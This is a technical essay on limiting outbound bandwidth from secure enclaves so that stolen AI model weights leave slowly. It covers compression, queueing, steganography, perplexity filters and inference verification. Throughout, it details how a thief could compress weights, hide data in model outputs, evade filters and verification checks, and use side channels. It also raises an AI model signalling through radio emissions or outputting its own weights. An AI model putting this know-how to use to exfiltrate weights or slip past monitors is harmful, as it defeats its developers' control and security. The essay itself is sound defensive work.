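If the model wrote a short book for everyone on Earth, the total output would be only a tenth of the model's size. Greenblatt later checked the number of tokens against a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. He assumed that a tenth came from GPT-4 and that usage would grow tenfold with each generation, which gave 2 × 10^14 tokens over six months.

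Since then, output has grown faster than Greenblatt expected, and models more slowly. If the commenter's estimate for Google is right, Google's models together would generate 8 × 10^14 tokens in about eight months at their July 2025 rate. The commenter also cites Elon Musk as saying that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 to 3 TB. Greenblatt's scaling would have made GPT-5 10 TB and GPT-6 100 TB, although he warned that better algorithms could make the models considerably smaller.

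Compression has also fallen short. Fabien Roger's experiment in an appendix to the post got below 1 bit per token with small models that always chose the most likely next token. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures. Later tests on real conversations reached about 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, the 8 billion books would take 140 TB, more than the hypothetical model.

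Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The user doesn't need to see it, so more of their work can stay inside the enclave. According to a later comment on the Redwood Research post, OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably used more computing per token shown to the user than the original GPT-4 did.

Greenblatt's 25% chance that upload limits would cheaply rule out remote theft now looks too optimistic for a large public service.

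### Acknowledgements

Some outgoing traffic exists only because of incoming traffic. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which most network software uses, a full packet usually holds 1,460 bytes of data, and the receiver commonly sends one acknowledgement for every two packets. The acknowledgement contains no data, but its headers take up 40 bytes. The ratio of incoming to outgoing data is therefore:

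(2 × 1,460) / 40 = 73

If the serial line carried only acknowledgements, data could enter at 73 times 11,520 bytes per second, or about 840 KB per second. Loading a 1 TB model would take nearly 14 days, during which no answers could leave. A one-way 10-gigabit link needs no acknowledgements and would load the same model in about 13 minutes.

In a one-way transfer, the sender gets no report of which packets were lost, so it can use an error-correcting code to add spare packets in advance. For example, it can calculate 10 extra packets from 100 packets of data so that the receiver can rebuild the data from any 100 of the 110. This makes the transfer 10% larger, which hardly matters on a fast link.

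Suppose the link loses 1% of its packets at random. A group of 110 packets then loses about one on average. A group fails if it loses more than ten, which happens about once in 58 million groups. A 1 TB file makes about 6.8 million groups, so the chance that at least one fails is roughly 11%. The enclave could request that group again in a few bytes. Real losses often come in bursts, so the sender should also mix packets from many groups to keep a burst from destroying one group. When the file is complete, the enclave can confirm it with a 32-byte fingerprint.

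Headers also add to the size of short outgoing messages. Users like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, which means sending a few tokens at a time. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests combining 128 users' answers into one message, with ten tokens per user. At the 0.1 bits per token he hopes for, the message holds 128 bits of text, but TCP's headers would add 320 bits. He therefore assumed the laboratory would write its own protocol, with a label of 8 or 16 bits for the whole batch.

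### Peaks and queues

A link can have enough capacity for the day's traffic and still cause delays. The 1,000 researchers' 300 MB is only 30% of what the serial line can carry in a day, but if they all work the same eight hours, it is 90% of the 332 MB the line can carry in that time.

How long they wait depends on how busy the line is. If requests arrive at random and answers vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives:

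average wait = average sending time × u / (1 − u)

A 3 KB answer takes 0.26 seconds to send. When 30% of the line's capacity is in use, the average wait before sending starts is about 0.1 seconds. The wait rises to about 2.5 seconds at 90% and about 13 seconds at 98%, so near full capacity a small increase in traffic causes a large increase in delay. Some answers take several times longer than these averages.

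Busy periods also cause delays after they end. If demand runs at twice the line's rate for an hour, 41 MB builds up in the queue. If demand then drops to half the line's rate, the queue takes two more hours to clear. A single large file can cause a similar delay, since a 100 MB log takes 2.4 hours to send and everything behind it has to wait.

Software in the enclave can reduce these delays by splitting large files into small pieces, sending short answers first, and holding bulk data until night. The link can carry another 660 MB in the 16 hours outside the working day. The hardware still enforces the cap, whatever this software does.

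Otherwise the laboratory has to leave more headroom, the gap between the cap and average legitimate traffic. More headroom shortens the queues, but it also gives an intruder spare capacity to use without slowing anyone down. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* raised this objection, and Rinberg accepted that real limits would need a buffer. He guessed that it would change his figures by less than a factor of ten.

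### Sending less

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to use less of the link's capacity. The simplest is to strip a model's intermediate reasoning (its "thinking tokens") from its answers before they leave. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, this cuts the traffic by a factor of ten.

But the reasoning is useful for oversight because it may show that a model is planning something its operators would not want. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposed storing it inside the enclave and having another AI model monitor it, so that only suspicious passages are released for people to read. He noted that this is more complicated for agents, which may need to refer back to earlier reasoning. The enclave would have to keep that text and label each piece so that later requests could refer to it.

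The enclave can also process results before sending them. A test of 10,000 questions with 2 KB answers produces 20 MB of text, but the average score fits in a few bytes. Similarly, if a model writes 16 answers and the best one is chosen inside the enclave, only that answer has to leave, which cuts traffic by 94%. But researchers often learn from unexpected details in the raw results that an aggregated score hides, so they would need a way to request individual answers.

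A more ambitious suggestion is to send out high-level plans for experiments and have less capable models in the wider SL5 Network carry them out. A plan of 2,000 tokens takes up 8 KB. If a weaker model then writes 200,000 tokens of code and commands to implement it, the enclave has sent 1% of what it would have sent by doing the work itself. The saving shrinks each time the weaker model gets stuck and the enclave has to send more help over the link, and it disappears if only the most capable model can do the detailed work.

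Finally, a laboratory can move systems that need large amounts of data into the enclave, so their traffic never reaches the boundary. This works for studying a model's internal values but not for experiments run by agents, because the standard keeps agents' untested programs out of the enclave.

Greenblatt proposed a middle option in which approved researchers work in an outer protected zone next to the inner one that holds the weights. Both zones limit outgoing data, but the inner zone's limit can be looser for traffic to the outer zone than for traffic to the outside world. The SL5 Network resembles this outer zone, but the standard puts its hard cap at the enclave boundary, so even data that leaves the enclave but stays within the network has to fit through the slow link.

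### Compressing the text

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, by Roy Rinberg, Annabelle Michael Carrell, Simon Henniger, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, tests how far a laboratory could shrink the text itself. Its most dependable method uses a language model to predict each token and spends fewer bits on tokens that the model expects. Under this scheme, called arithmetic coding, a token with probability p costs about:

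−log2(p) bits

A token takes 1 bit to encode if the model gives it a 50% probability, about 0.014 bits at 99%, and about 10 bits at 0.1%. The receiver runs the same model to get the same predictions and uses them to decode the exact text.

The predicting model can be a small public one, since both sides need a copy and the outer copy has less protection. Rinberg and his co-authors used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, counting the original as about 15 bits per token. They then trained adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model to a particular subject. With the right adapter, the figure fell to 9%, or about 1.4 bits per token, which is about 23 times smaller than plain text at 4 bytes per token.

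In practice, software has to guess the subject from the user's question. It chose the right adapter only 55% of the time, but the result was still 10% because the wrong adapters also helped. The benefit depends on the text, and on Wikipedia articles adapters improved the result only from 17.6% to 14.8%.

If an exact copy is unnecessary, the model can rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the compressed size from 7.3% to 3.9% of the original answer's size, and choosing the smallest of ten rewrites reduced it to 3.4%. The rewrites were about four times shorter but had fewer predictable phrases, so they compressed less well per character. Choosing the smallest rewrite barely changed the proportion of correct answers. The tests did not measure whether people found the shorter answers clear or useful.

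The paper's most extreme method sends only answers to yes-or-no questions. A small model (Claude Haiku) attempts a problem and writes ten questions about its own solution. A stronger model (Claude Opus) answers them, and Haiku tries again. The enclave can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only ten bits have to leave. For comparison, full answers to the mathematics problems averaged 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, each.

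Among problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, the exchange corrected 23% to 72% of Haiku's answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But Haiku did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, which needs no data from the enclave. On a set of programming tasks, for example, it corrected 36% by itself and 38% with Opus's answers. Using 100 questions instead of ten produced small and inconsistent gains.

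The evidence for the ten bits is even weaker in a more realistic test. The paper is inconsistent about whether Opus could see the correct solutions in the main experiment. In a variant where Opus could not see them and a judge could stop the questions early, the exchange corrected an average of 22.0% of Haiku's failures across the eight problem sets, compared with 21.9% when Haiku worked alone.

A laboratory would also need a fallback for when the questions failed. If ten bits were enough for 30% of answers and the other 70% were compressed to 9% of their original size, the average would be about 6.3%. The failures would account for nearly all the traffic, so the ten-bit answers would save much less than their size suggests.

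Compression also takes computing power, because a model has to process every token at both ends. To handle the 30,000 agents' 1.5 million tokens per second, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 21 quadrillion operations per second on each side, or roughly 50 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed. The receiving side would probably need more, because it has to recover each token before it can predict the next.

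The two sides must also make identical predictions. Different chips, or even different groupings of requests on the same chip, can round numbers differently, and one small mismatch can garble the rest of a message. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests matching the hardware and software at both ends, restarting the code at intervals to contain errors, or adding extra bits to keep the two sides synchronized. For the question method, it also proposes a fast inbound data diode, which would let the outer model send its questions directly while the answers still used only ten bits.

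### Whether automated research fits

The SL5 Standard assumes that models are much larger than their outputs. This assumption is hardest to meet in automated AI research, the main use the standard was written for. The 30,000 agents write 518 GB a day, so if all their text crosses the boundary, as much data leaves every two days as a 1 TB model contains.

The methods for sending less can change this result dramatically:

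| Measure, added to those above it | Data per day |
|---|---|
| None: all tokens at 4 bytes each | 518 GB |
| Keep reasoning inside (assumed to be 90% of tokens) | 52 GB |
| Compress the rest to 1.4 bits per token | 2.3 GB |
| Send plans for weaker models to carry out (assumed tenfold saving) | 0.23 GB |

The final figure would fit easily on the serial line, but it is optimistic because the savings overlap. A dense plan has fewer predictable phrases than ordinary code, so it will probably compress less well. Some agents' output will also contain little reasoning to remove.

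The comparison also depends on the time period, which Thiergart and colleagues do not specify. The agents' output of 2.3 GB a day is tiny compared with a 1 TB model, but it adds up to 840 GB in a year. For a cap to delay theft for a year, it must therefore keep average traffic below 2.7 GB a day for each terabyte of weights.

For automated research, the assumption that legitimate traffic will fit through a slow link is best treated as a design target. A laboratory could meet it by deciding in advance which outputs its agents may send, but connecting existing agents without such limits would overwhelm the link. How much these limits would slow research is unknown, since nobody has published a trial of them with thousands of agents.

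### Training across several sites

Training one model across several buildings is harder to do under a cap. Normally, each group of chips works on a different part of the training data, and the groups combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 500 billion parameters, each site would send out about 1 TB per step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. This traffic stays inside the boundary when all the chips are in one enclave, but sending it between enclaves would require a link far faster than any useful cap.

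DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets sites exchange updates less often. Each site takes about 500 steps on its own before the sites combine their changes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site sends a 1 TB update every 83 minutes, which is still about 17 TB a day. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would reduce that to 170 GB a day, or 16 megabits per second.

Reinforcement learning (RL) splits more naturally across enclaves. The model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the attempts that went well. Other enclaves could generate the attempts and send them to the training enclave as text. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take up 40 GB, or under 2 GB after compression to 1.4 bits per token. But those enclaves need the latest weights to make useful attempts, so each update would send another 1 TB out of the training enclave.

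Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. They mention a speculative alternative, RL with gradients exchanged once a day on physical media. Each site would then work from weights up to a day old, which may make training less efficient. They list as an open question whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough against states, and they invite ideas for distributed training if such links can't be.

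Some fine-tuning updates could be sent over the slow link. A laboratory can train an adapter of the kind used for text compression instead of changing every weight. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a typical adapter size of 10 to 200 MB. A 100 MB adapter would cross the serial line in 2.4 hours, so two enclaves that already held the same model could exchange a new version every night.

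## Choosing the cap for a given model

Dividing the size of the weights file by the speed of the link gives a first estimate of how long theft takes, but it assumes that the thief sends the whole file and has the whole link. A fuller formula allows for compression and for a thief who gets only part of the link:

T = qW / (sR)

- T is the time the theft takes, in seconds.
- W is the size of the weights file, in bits.
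- q is the fraction of the file left after the thief compresses it.
- R is the combined maximum rate, in bits per second, of all the links out of every enclave that holds the model.
- s is the share of R that the thief can use.

For a 1 TB model with q and s both equal to 1, the times are:

| Link | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| Serial line at 9,600 baud | 33 years |
| Serial line at 115,200 baud | 2.75 years |
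| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |

The two serial figures include the marker bits around each byte. A thief who drops those bits needs only 26 years and 2.2 years, respectively, so the calculations below use the higher data rate.

Suppose instead that a thief halves the file and can use a fifth of a 10-megabit link. Then q is 0.5, s is 0.2 and the theft takes:

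(0.5 × 8 trillion) / (0.2 × 10 million) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

Planning around the 23 days would be risky. Some filter or monitor holds the thief to a fifth of the link, and a thief who defeats it finishes in under five days. Only a calculation with s = 1 gives a guarantee, because it depends on nothing except the link's hardware. Even that guarantee covers only the number of bits that leave. The value of q is an estimate of how few bits a thief needs, and it has fallen as compression methods have improved.

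### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief who wants a perfect copy gains little from compression. Cloudflare's *Unweight* describes making a language model 22% smaller without losing quality, a q of 0.78.

A thief who accepts some damage can do much better. Companies that compress models to run them more cheaply usually stop at about 4 bits per parameter, a quarter of the usual 16, because the compressed model still has to run fast. A thief can use a format that is slow to unpack and repair the model after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a method with three stages:

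1. Divide each layer's weights into small groups and build a codebook, a short list of typical groups. Replace each group with the number of the closest entry. If a group has eight weights and the codebook has 256 entries, each number takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per weight, plus the space for the codebook itself.
2. Calculate the remaining error in each group and compress that in the same way, up to four times.
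3. After the theft, rebuild approximate weights from the codebooks and fine-tune the model on ordinary text until it recovers.

They measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
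| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

Compression to 1.15 bits per parameter shrank the smaller model by a factor of about 14, and the model kept 95% of its margin over random guessing. The larger model kept only about half of its margin at 1.5 bits. However, it was repaired with only 50 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that large models are harder to compress. On the larger model, the new method outperformed an existing one only under extreme compression. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the two methods did about equally well.

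Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress better. They compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160 times smaller, and the rebuilt weights were close to the originals. But they measured only the numerical error in the weights and did not run the rebuilt model on any test. The evidence for a q of 1/160 is therefore much weaker than for 1/14, which itself rests on a single small model and a test of knowledge. Compression may do more harm to long chains of reasoning, because one mistake can spoil the rest.

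A state could obtain enough computing power for the repair. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 500-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes 3 × 10^21 operations. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could do that in a day. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to the model, fine-tuning would take about 1,000 chips a month.

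The next table shows how compression affects the time needed to steal a 500-billion-parameter model, which takes up 1 TB at 16 bits per parameter.

| Copy the thief accepts | Size | At 115,200 bit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, uncompressed | 1 TB | 2.2 years | 9 days |
| Exact, 22% smaller | 780 GB | 1.7 years | 7 days |
| 4 bits per parameter | 250 GB | 201 days | 2.3 days |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 72 GB | 58 days | 16 hours |
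| 0.1 bits per parameter (performance untested) | 6 GB | 5 days | 1.4 hours |

The 4-bit row is a sensible minimum for planning, since companies already run models in that form. A cautious laboratory would plan for the 1.15-bit row. A laboratory that already stores its weights at 8 or 4 bits per parameter should calculate the compressed size from the parameter count, because dividing its current file size by 14 would count some of the savings twice.

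Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress by fine-tuning a model with a penalty for correlations among its weights, since a codebook exploits those correlations. The compressed size rose by only 3% to 10%, which would lengthen a 58-day theft to at most 64 days.

In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggested a different defence, which is to regularly shuffle a model's neurons in ways that leave its answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo one such scheme for a single layer with a standard matrix calculation and a few dozen steps of training, though recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder. But a thief who controls the enclave's storage could defeat the shuffling by saving one complete copy on the first day and sending pieces of that.

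### The share of the link a thief can use

Two kinds of capacity are open to a thief. One is the part of the link that legitimate traffic leaves idle. The other is the room for hiding data inside legitimate traffic, a practice called steganography. If legitimate traffic takes up a fraction u of the link and a thief can replace a fraction h of that traffic with stolen data, then:

s = (1 − u) + u × h

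On a line that is 30% busy, a thief who can't hide anything in real messages can still use the other 70% of the capacity. Filtering real messages therefore does little unless something also blocks the idle capacity. A checking device between the enclave and the slow link could do this by passing only approved messages and filling the gaps with data it generates itself. Blocking the idle capacity reduces s to u × h.

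For ordinary text, Brown and colleagues take h to be about 0.1, based on a method that hides up to 5 bits in an English word of about 40 bits. Images, sound and video may have room for more hidden data. A thief who hides too much in a message risks spoiling it. Greenblatt argued that users would notice strange or poor answers, which makes it hard to hide data at a high rate in text that people read. This protection is weaker when the readers are programs.

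Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a small language model to score how predictable all outgoing text is. Weights written out as text would be very unpredictable, so the filter would block or flag them. Even a loose filter could help. If it let through 1 GB of unchecked data a day, exfiltrating a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days, though Karvonen noted that compressing the weights would shorten this.

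A thief can evade the filter by hiding data in natural-sounding sentences. The filter has to check the text before the enclave compresses it, because well-compressed text looks as random as stolen weights. It also has to run on a machine the thief doesn't control.

### Checking that the model wrote the output

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a stronger check, which reruns the model with the same random seed to see whether it produces the same text.

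A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate step called sampling picks one using a random number derived from a seed. Rounding differences between computers occasionally change the choice. But once the seed is known, only one choice is plausible for about 98% of output tokens, so a thief who wants to go unnoticed can hide data only in the remaining 2% or so.

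The system works as follows:

1. A trusted log records each question, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random. It feeds the question and answer through its own copy of the model and calculates which token the seed should have selected at each position.
3. It scores each token by the chance that an honest server would have picked it, allowing for rounding errors.
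4. Tokens with high scores count as safe. A low-scoring token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's likeliest choices at that point, and as dangerous otherwise.
5. Staff investigate users, servers or periods with too many bad tokens.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the server already has the whole text and can process every position at once. Throughput is typically three to ten times higher than when generating one token at a time.

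Rinberg and his co-authors calculated an upper limit on what any attack could achieve, rather than trying to build the best one. If four tokens would pass as safe at some position, the thief's choice among them carries at most log2(4), or 2 bits. A suspicious token drawn from the top eight carries at most 3 bits. A dangerous token could be anything in the vocabulary, so its limit is about 16 bits. Averaging these limits over many answers gives the most a thief could hide per token.

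The tests ran four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, generating up to 500 tokens per prompt. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was less than 0.5% of the 16 bits, or about 0.08 bits per token. The system wrongly marked about 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. The paper's abstract leaves out the percent sign, which makes this error rate look 100 times higher. Longer prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the method slightly.

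An error rate of 0.01% per token still produces many false alarms. An honest 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. If 30,000 agents together wrote 1.5 million tokens per second and the server checked them all, it would wrongly mark 150 tokens every second. The laboratory could not investigate each one, so it would have to look for patterns over time or regenerate the affected answers.

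The hidden share can also exceed 0.5% on a link that carries compressed text, because the method limits hidden data per token and compression shrinks everything else without lowering that limit. If honest text takes up 1.4 bits per token, 0.08 hidden bits are about 6% of the traffic. A laboratory therefore can't multiply the reduction in traffic from text compression by the 200-fold slowdown from checking.

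The two still work well together. Suppose the agents keep 90% of their tokens inside the enclave and send out the other 10%, at 150,000 tokens per second. If a thief could hide 0.08 bits in each token sent out, that would be 12,000 bits per second. At that rate, stealing an uncompressed 1 TB model would take 21 years, and stealing a copy compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter would take about a year and a half. The verification server would also have to check the reasoning that stays inside, because each later token depends on it.

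These estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs honest code, and its own outgoing link is too slow to leak the weights.
- The log records every message correctly, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The thief cannot predict which messages the server will check.
- The thief cannot choose the random numbers. Someone who can try many seeds and keep the most useful one can send data in text that passes every test.
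- Every message out answers a message in, and there are no side channels such as timing.

An outside accomplice might also choose prompts that give the model unusually many plausible next tokens. Rinberg et al. list this as an open question. The method applies only to text that comes straight from the model, so it cannot check logs, metrics or results that other software has summarised. It also doesn't help if the model will output its own weights.

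Checking a small random sample of messages can be enough to detect theft. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, checking 460 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. But checking messages after they leave doesn't prevent the theft. To prevent it, the server has to check and approve every message before it leaves.

A laboratory facing the attacker that Thiergart and colleagues assume should expect at least one of these assumptions to fail eventually. Output checking would probably make a theft take longer than the cap alone would require, but it is a poor reason to raise the cap.

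### Whether anyone would notice

A common objection to planning for s = 1 is that a thief who filled the link would crowd out all legitimate traffic. One reader made this point to Rinberg using OpenAI as the example, arguing that someone would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. On this view, what matters is the link's spare capacity and how long a thief can get away with an obvious attack.

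Rinberg agreed that someone would notice, but still valued the cap as a backstop. Anyone who thinks a thief would control only a tenth of the traffic can multiply the time needed to steal the weights by ten. The limit is easy to check because it is either enforced by fewer than 200 lines of code or set by the bandwidth of the wire.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes thefts by speed. Some finish before people can react, some take days or weeks, giving staff time to step in, and some take so long that the model may have lost its value. Rinberg sees the cap as a way to rule out the fastest thefts and relies on monitoring to slow the middle group to the pace of the slowest.

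The objection is strongest for a busy link. A research group whose line is 90% full during working hours would see long queues as soon as a thief added much traffic. The objection is weak when the link has plenty of spare capacity. If 1,000 researchers use 30% of a 115,200-bit-per-second line, a thief who uses the other 70% can steal an uncompressed 1 TB model in 3.1 years, compared with 2.2 years with the whole line. If the thief always lets the researchers' messages go first, they would see almost no delay.

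On faster links, the alarm may come too late to stop the theft. At 10 megabits per second, copying the model at 1.15 bits per parameter takes 16 hours, so a thief who started on Friday evening could finish on Saturday morning. Someone would have to notice the traffic, understand it and disconnect the link overnight.

Brown and colleagues put detection into numbers by assuming that the defender has the same chance p of discovering the theft each day:

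chance of success = (1 − p)^(days needed)

In one paper's example, a public service runs a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, stored in 3.6 TB. The thief controls 200,000 user accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and hides data in a tenth of that text. Sending the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days. If the chance of discovery is 0.1% each day, the thief has about a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%.

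The formula also gives the delay a laboratory needs if it relies on detection. For a thief to have only a 1% chance of success, the theft must take 44 days if the daily chance of discovery is 10%, 458 days if it is 1%, and over 12 years if it is 0.1%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the greater risk of discovery for a thief who sends more data. A larger problem is that nobody knows the daily chance of discovering a state's best team. If such a team could avoid discovery, the delay would help only by making the model out of date before the theft ended.

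### Copies at several sites

R in the formula is a sum across enclaves, because a thief who has broken into several that hold the same model can take a different part from each. With four enclaves that have one 115,200-bit-per-second line each, the thief can copy out an uncompressed 1 TB model in 201 days, compared with 2.2 years from a single enclave. If the model is compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, copying it from all four takes two weeks.

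To keep the original delay, the laboratory has to divide one total cap among its sites:

cap per site = total cap / number of sites

If the sites share the work equally, each also has less to send. But small groups have more uneven demand than large ones, so four slow links need more combined headroom than a single link with the same total capacity. Holding the model at fewer sites is a less burdensome way to protect it than slowing every link.

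The enclaves probably run the same signed software and use equipment from the same suppliers, so a flaw that lets a thief into one site may let them into all of them. The thief could also attack the sites at different times, taking half of the model from one site this year and the other half from another next year, as long as both held the same version.

A standby line that can run alongside the main one doubles the site's cap, so if the laboratory wants a backup, a mechanical switch should connect only one line at a time.

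A similar problem arises when a single site holds models of different sizes, because the cap has to suit the smallest model that needs protection. Suppose an enclave holds a 1 TB model and a 30-billion-parameter version trained to imitate it. The smaller model, at 60 GB, could be sent out over the serial line in 48 days, or in three and a half days if compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. Greenblatt made the related point that upload limits protect weaker models less well or at greater cost, because these models tend to be small and heavily used. The laboratory could give such a model its own enclave with a slower link, or decide that losing it would be tolerable.

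### How long theft should take

Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how long theft must take. One possible yardstick is the time until anyone can download an equally capable model for free. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that held for every model and every skill, a thief who needed longer than four months would get a model no better than one they could download for free.

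There are good reasons to want a longer time. The lag is an overall estimate, and open models could be much further behind in the abilities a laboratory worries about most, such as finding flaws in software. Outsiders can compare only released models, and the covered models in an enclave may never be released. The lag could also grow if companies stopped publishing open models. The time starts when the thief gets access, which could be soon after training ends and well before any public release.

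The table shows the highest total rate that would give each delay for a 500-billion-parameter model, assuming the thief can use the whole link.

| Required delay | Thief sends the full 1 TB | Thief sends 4 bits per parameter | Thief sends 1.15 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 760 kbit/s | 190 kbit/s | 55 kbit/s |
| 1 year | 254 kbit/s | 63 kbit/s | 18 kbit/s |
| 3 years | 85 kbit/s | 21 kbit/s | 6 kbit/s |

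These rates are enough for some kinds of work. A thousand researchers reading model output need about 28 kilobits per second on average. Text compression reduces that to just over 1, which fits every entry. The 30,000 agents need about 213 kilobits per second, even with their reasoning kept inside and the rest compressed. That rate is compatible with a one-year delay only if the thief can't compress the weights. Sending out plans for weaker models to carry out might reduce the need to 21 kilobits per second, which would allow a four-month delay against the strongest tested compression, but not quite a year.

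A larger model eases the conflict, because every rate in the table rises in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, the one-year cap is 182 kilobits per second.

The laboratory can also shorten the time a model is worth protecting. If it replaces the model every six months and securely erases the old one, a thief who needs a year to copy the model out loses access halfway through. This helps only if the laboratory erases every copy, including any the thief has hidden in the enclave's storage. The thief would also keep whatever had already left the enclave, although Brown and colleagues assume a partial model is worth far less than a complete one.

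### Changing the cap later

Limits tend to loosen in small steps. A team with a deadline asks for twice the rate, or an outage leads to a temporary exception, and nobody restores the old limit. Each request may be reasonable on its own, and if the limit is set in software, a single administrator can grant it in a minute.

With a fixed link, raising the cap requires buying and installing new hardware, and several people have to agree to both. The delay gives someone time to recalculate how quickly the model's weights could be sent out. Staff also have an incentive to look for ways to send less data before they ask for more capacity. A laboratory under pressure to raise the cap could still add a second slow line, then a third, so the rule has to cover the number of lines as well as the speed of each.

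Raising the cap is hard to undo in one respect, because lowering it again does not recover data that left in the meantime. If a theft is already under way, the higher cap also gives less delay than its rate suggests. Suppose a thief has used a 115,200-bit-per-second line for a year and has sent 454 GB of a 1 TB model. If the laboratory then installs a 10-megabit-per-second link, the rest leaves in five days, whereas the whole model would have taken nine.

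Most of the cost of replacing a repeater is labor, because the parts are cheap. Staff have to obtain a device they trust, inspect it for tampering, test that it cannot exceed its rate, install it under supervision and seal it. Work that depends on the link stops until they finish. A laboratory that uses a custom link and has no spares will probably also wait a long time for a replacement.

A laboratory can do much of this work in advance. It could keep inspected repeaters at a few approved speeds, or build its cap from several identical lines. If it used eight lines of 14,400 bits per second instead of one at 115,200, staff could halve the cap by removing four lines, and they would already have tested the four that remained.

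The laboratory should review the cap whenever it brings in a new model. A larger model takes longer to steal over the existing link, so the cap can stay the same unless traffic grows too. A smaller model with the same abilities, or a better way to compress weights, immediately shortens the time needed to steal them, so the laboratory needs a slower link. Traffic can also outgrow the link. If the cap is three times the average traffic and traffic doubles every six months, average traffic reaches the cap in under ten months.

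## Routes around the link and losses that fit through it

An outbound cap protects a model only if the capped link is the enclave's only way out. One forgotten network port running at 1 gigabit per second would let out a 1 TB model in a little over two hours, however slow the official link. The cap also gives thieves a reason to look for other exits. A reader who reviewed the Redwood Research post praised upload limits for slowing theft enough to force thieves into physical attacks. Such attacks are riskier for the thief, but a slow link doesn't stop them.

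### Other ways out of an enclave

Besides their main network ports, servers usually have a port that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. These ports connect to a separate management network. Power cables and cooling pipes run into the building from outside, and staff and repair engineers carry equipment in and out.

| Way out | Control |
|---|---|
| Maintenance ports | Remove or seal them, and have two people present for every repair |
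| Management network | Keep it inside the enclave and send its reports over the slow link |
| Storage media | Keep a register of drives, search people leaving, and destroy old drives on site |
| Radio | Remove wireless parts and shield the racks |
| Power lines | Filter them where they leave the shielded area |
| Cooling pipes | Ground them or insert a section that does not conduct electricity |
| Sound and vibration | Leave air gaps between racks and mount them on vibration-absorbing feet |
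| Light | Build without windows and ban cameras |
| Hidden hardware | Inspect equipment before use and at intervals afterwards |
| Copies of the weights held elsewhere | Keep a record of every copy and allow none outside an enclave |

Thiergart and colleagues include many of these controls. They ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from "Red Zones", the secured areas that contain all of the SL5 Network's equipment, and staff must physically remove or disable wireless parts. They allow windows only where safety codes require them, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in.

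The management network is harder to deal with because the laboratory can't simply remove it. If it has its own cable to the wider network, that cable is a second exit, and its speed counts towards the combined rate of all the links. Keeping the administrators' computers inside the enclave avoids this, but staff then have to enter the enclave to use them.

The last row of the table, extra copies of the weights, is easy to overlook. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*, a law firm's summary of RAND's attack categories, mentions copies that become vulnerable because nobody monitors them. The slow link does not limit how fast data can leave an ordinary server that holds a backup or an old test copy.

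### Shielded racks and the lines that enter them

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a state could extract secrets from these signals, and that an advanced AI model might vary them deliberately to send messages. The standard therefore requires shielded racks for enclave systems that process covered models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 dB, a factor of 10 billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

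That figure comes from the US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which sets rules for building and testing shielded rooms. Testers measure around the whole door frame, at the air ducts and filters, and at any joint they can reach, because shielding tends to fail at openings. They also test the walls, floor and ceiling, and the worst reading becomes the rating for the whole enclosure. Every line that enters needs an isolating device, and the power filters must provide at least 100 dB of attenuation over the same frequency range.

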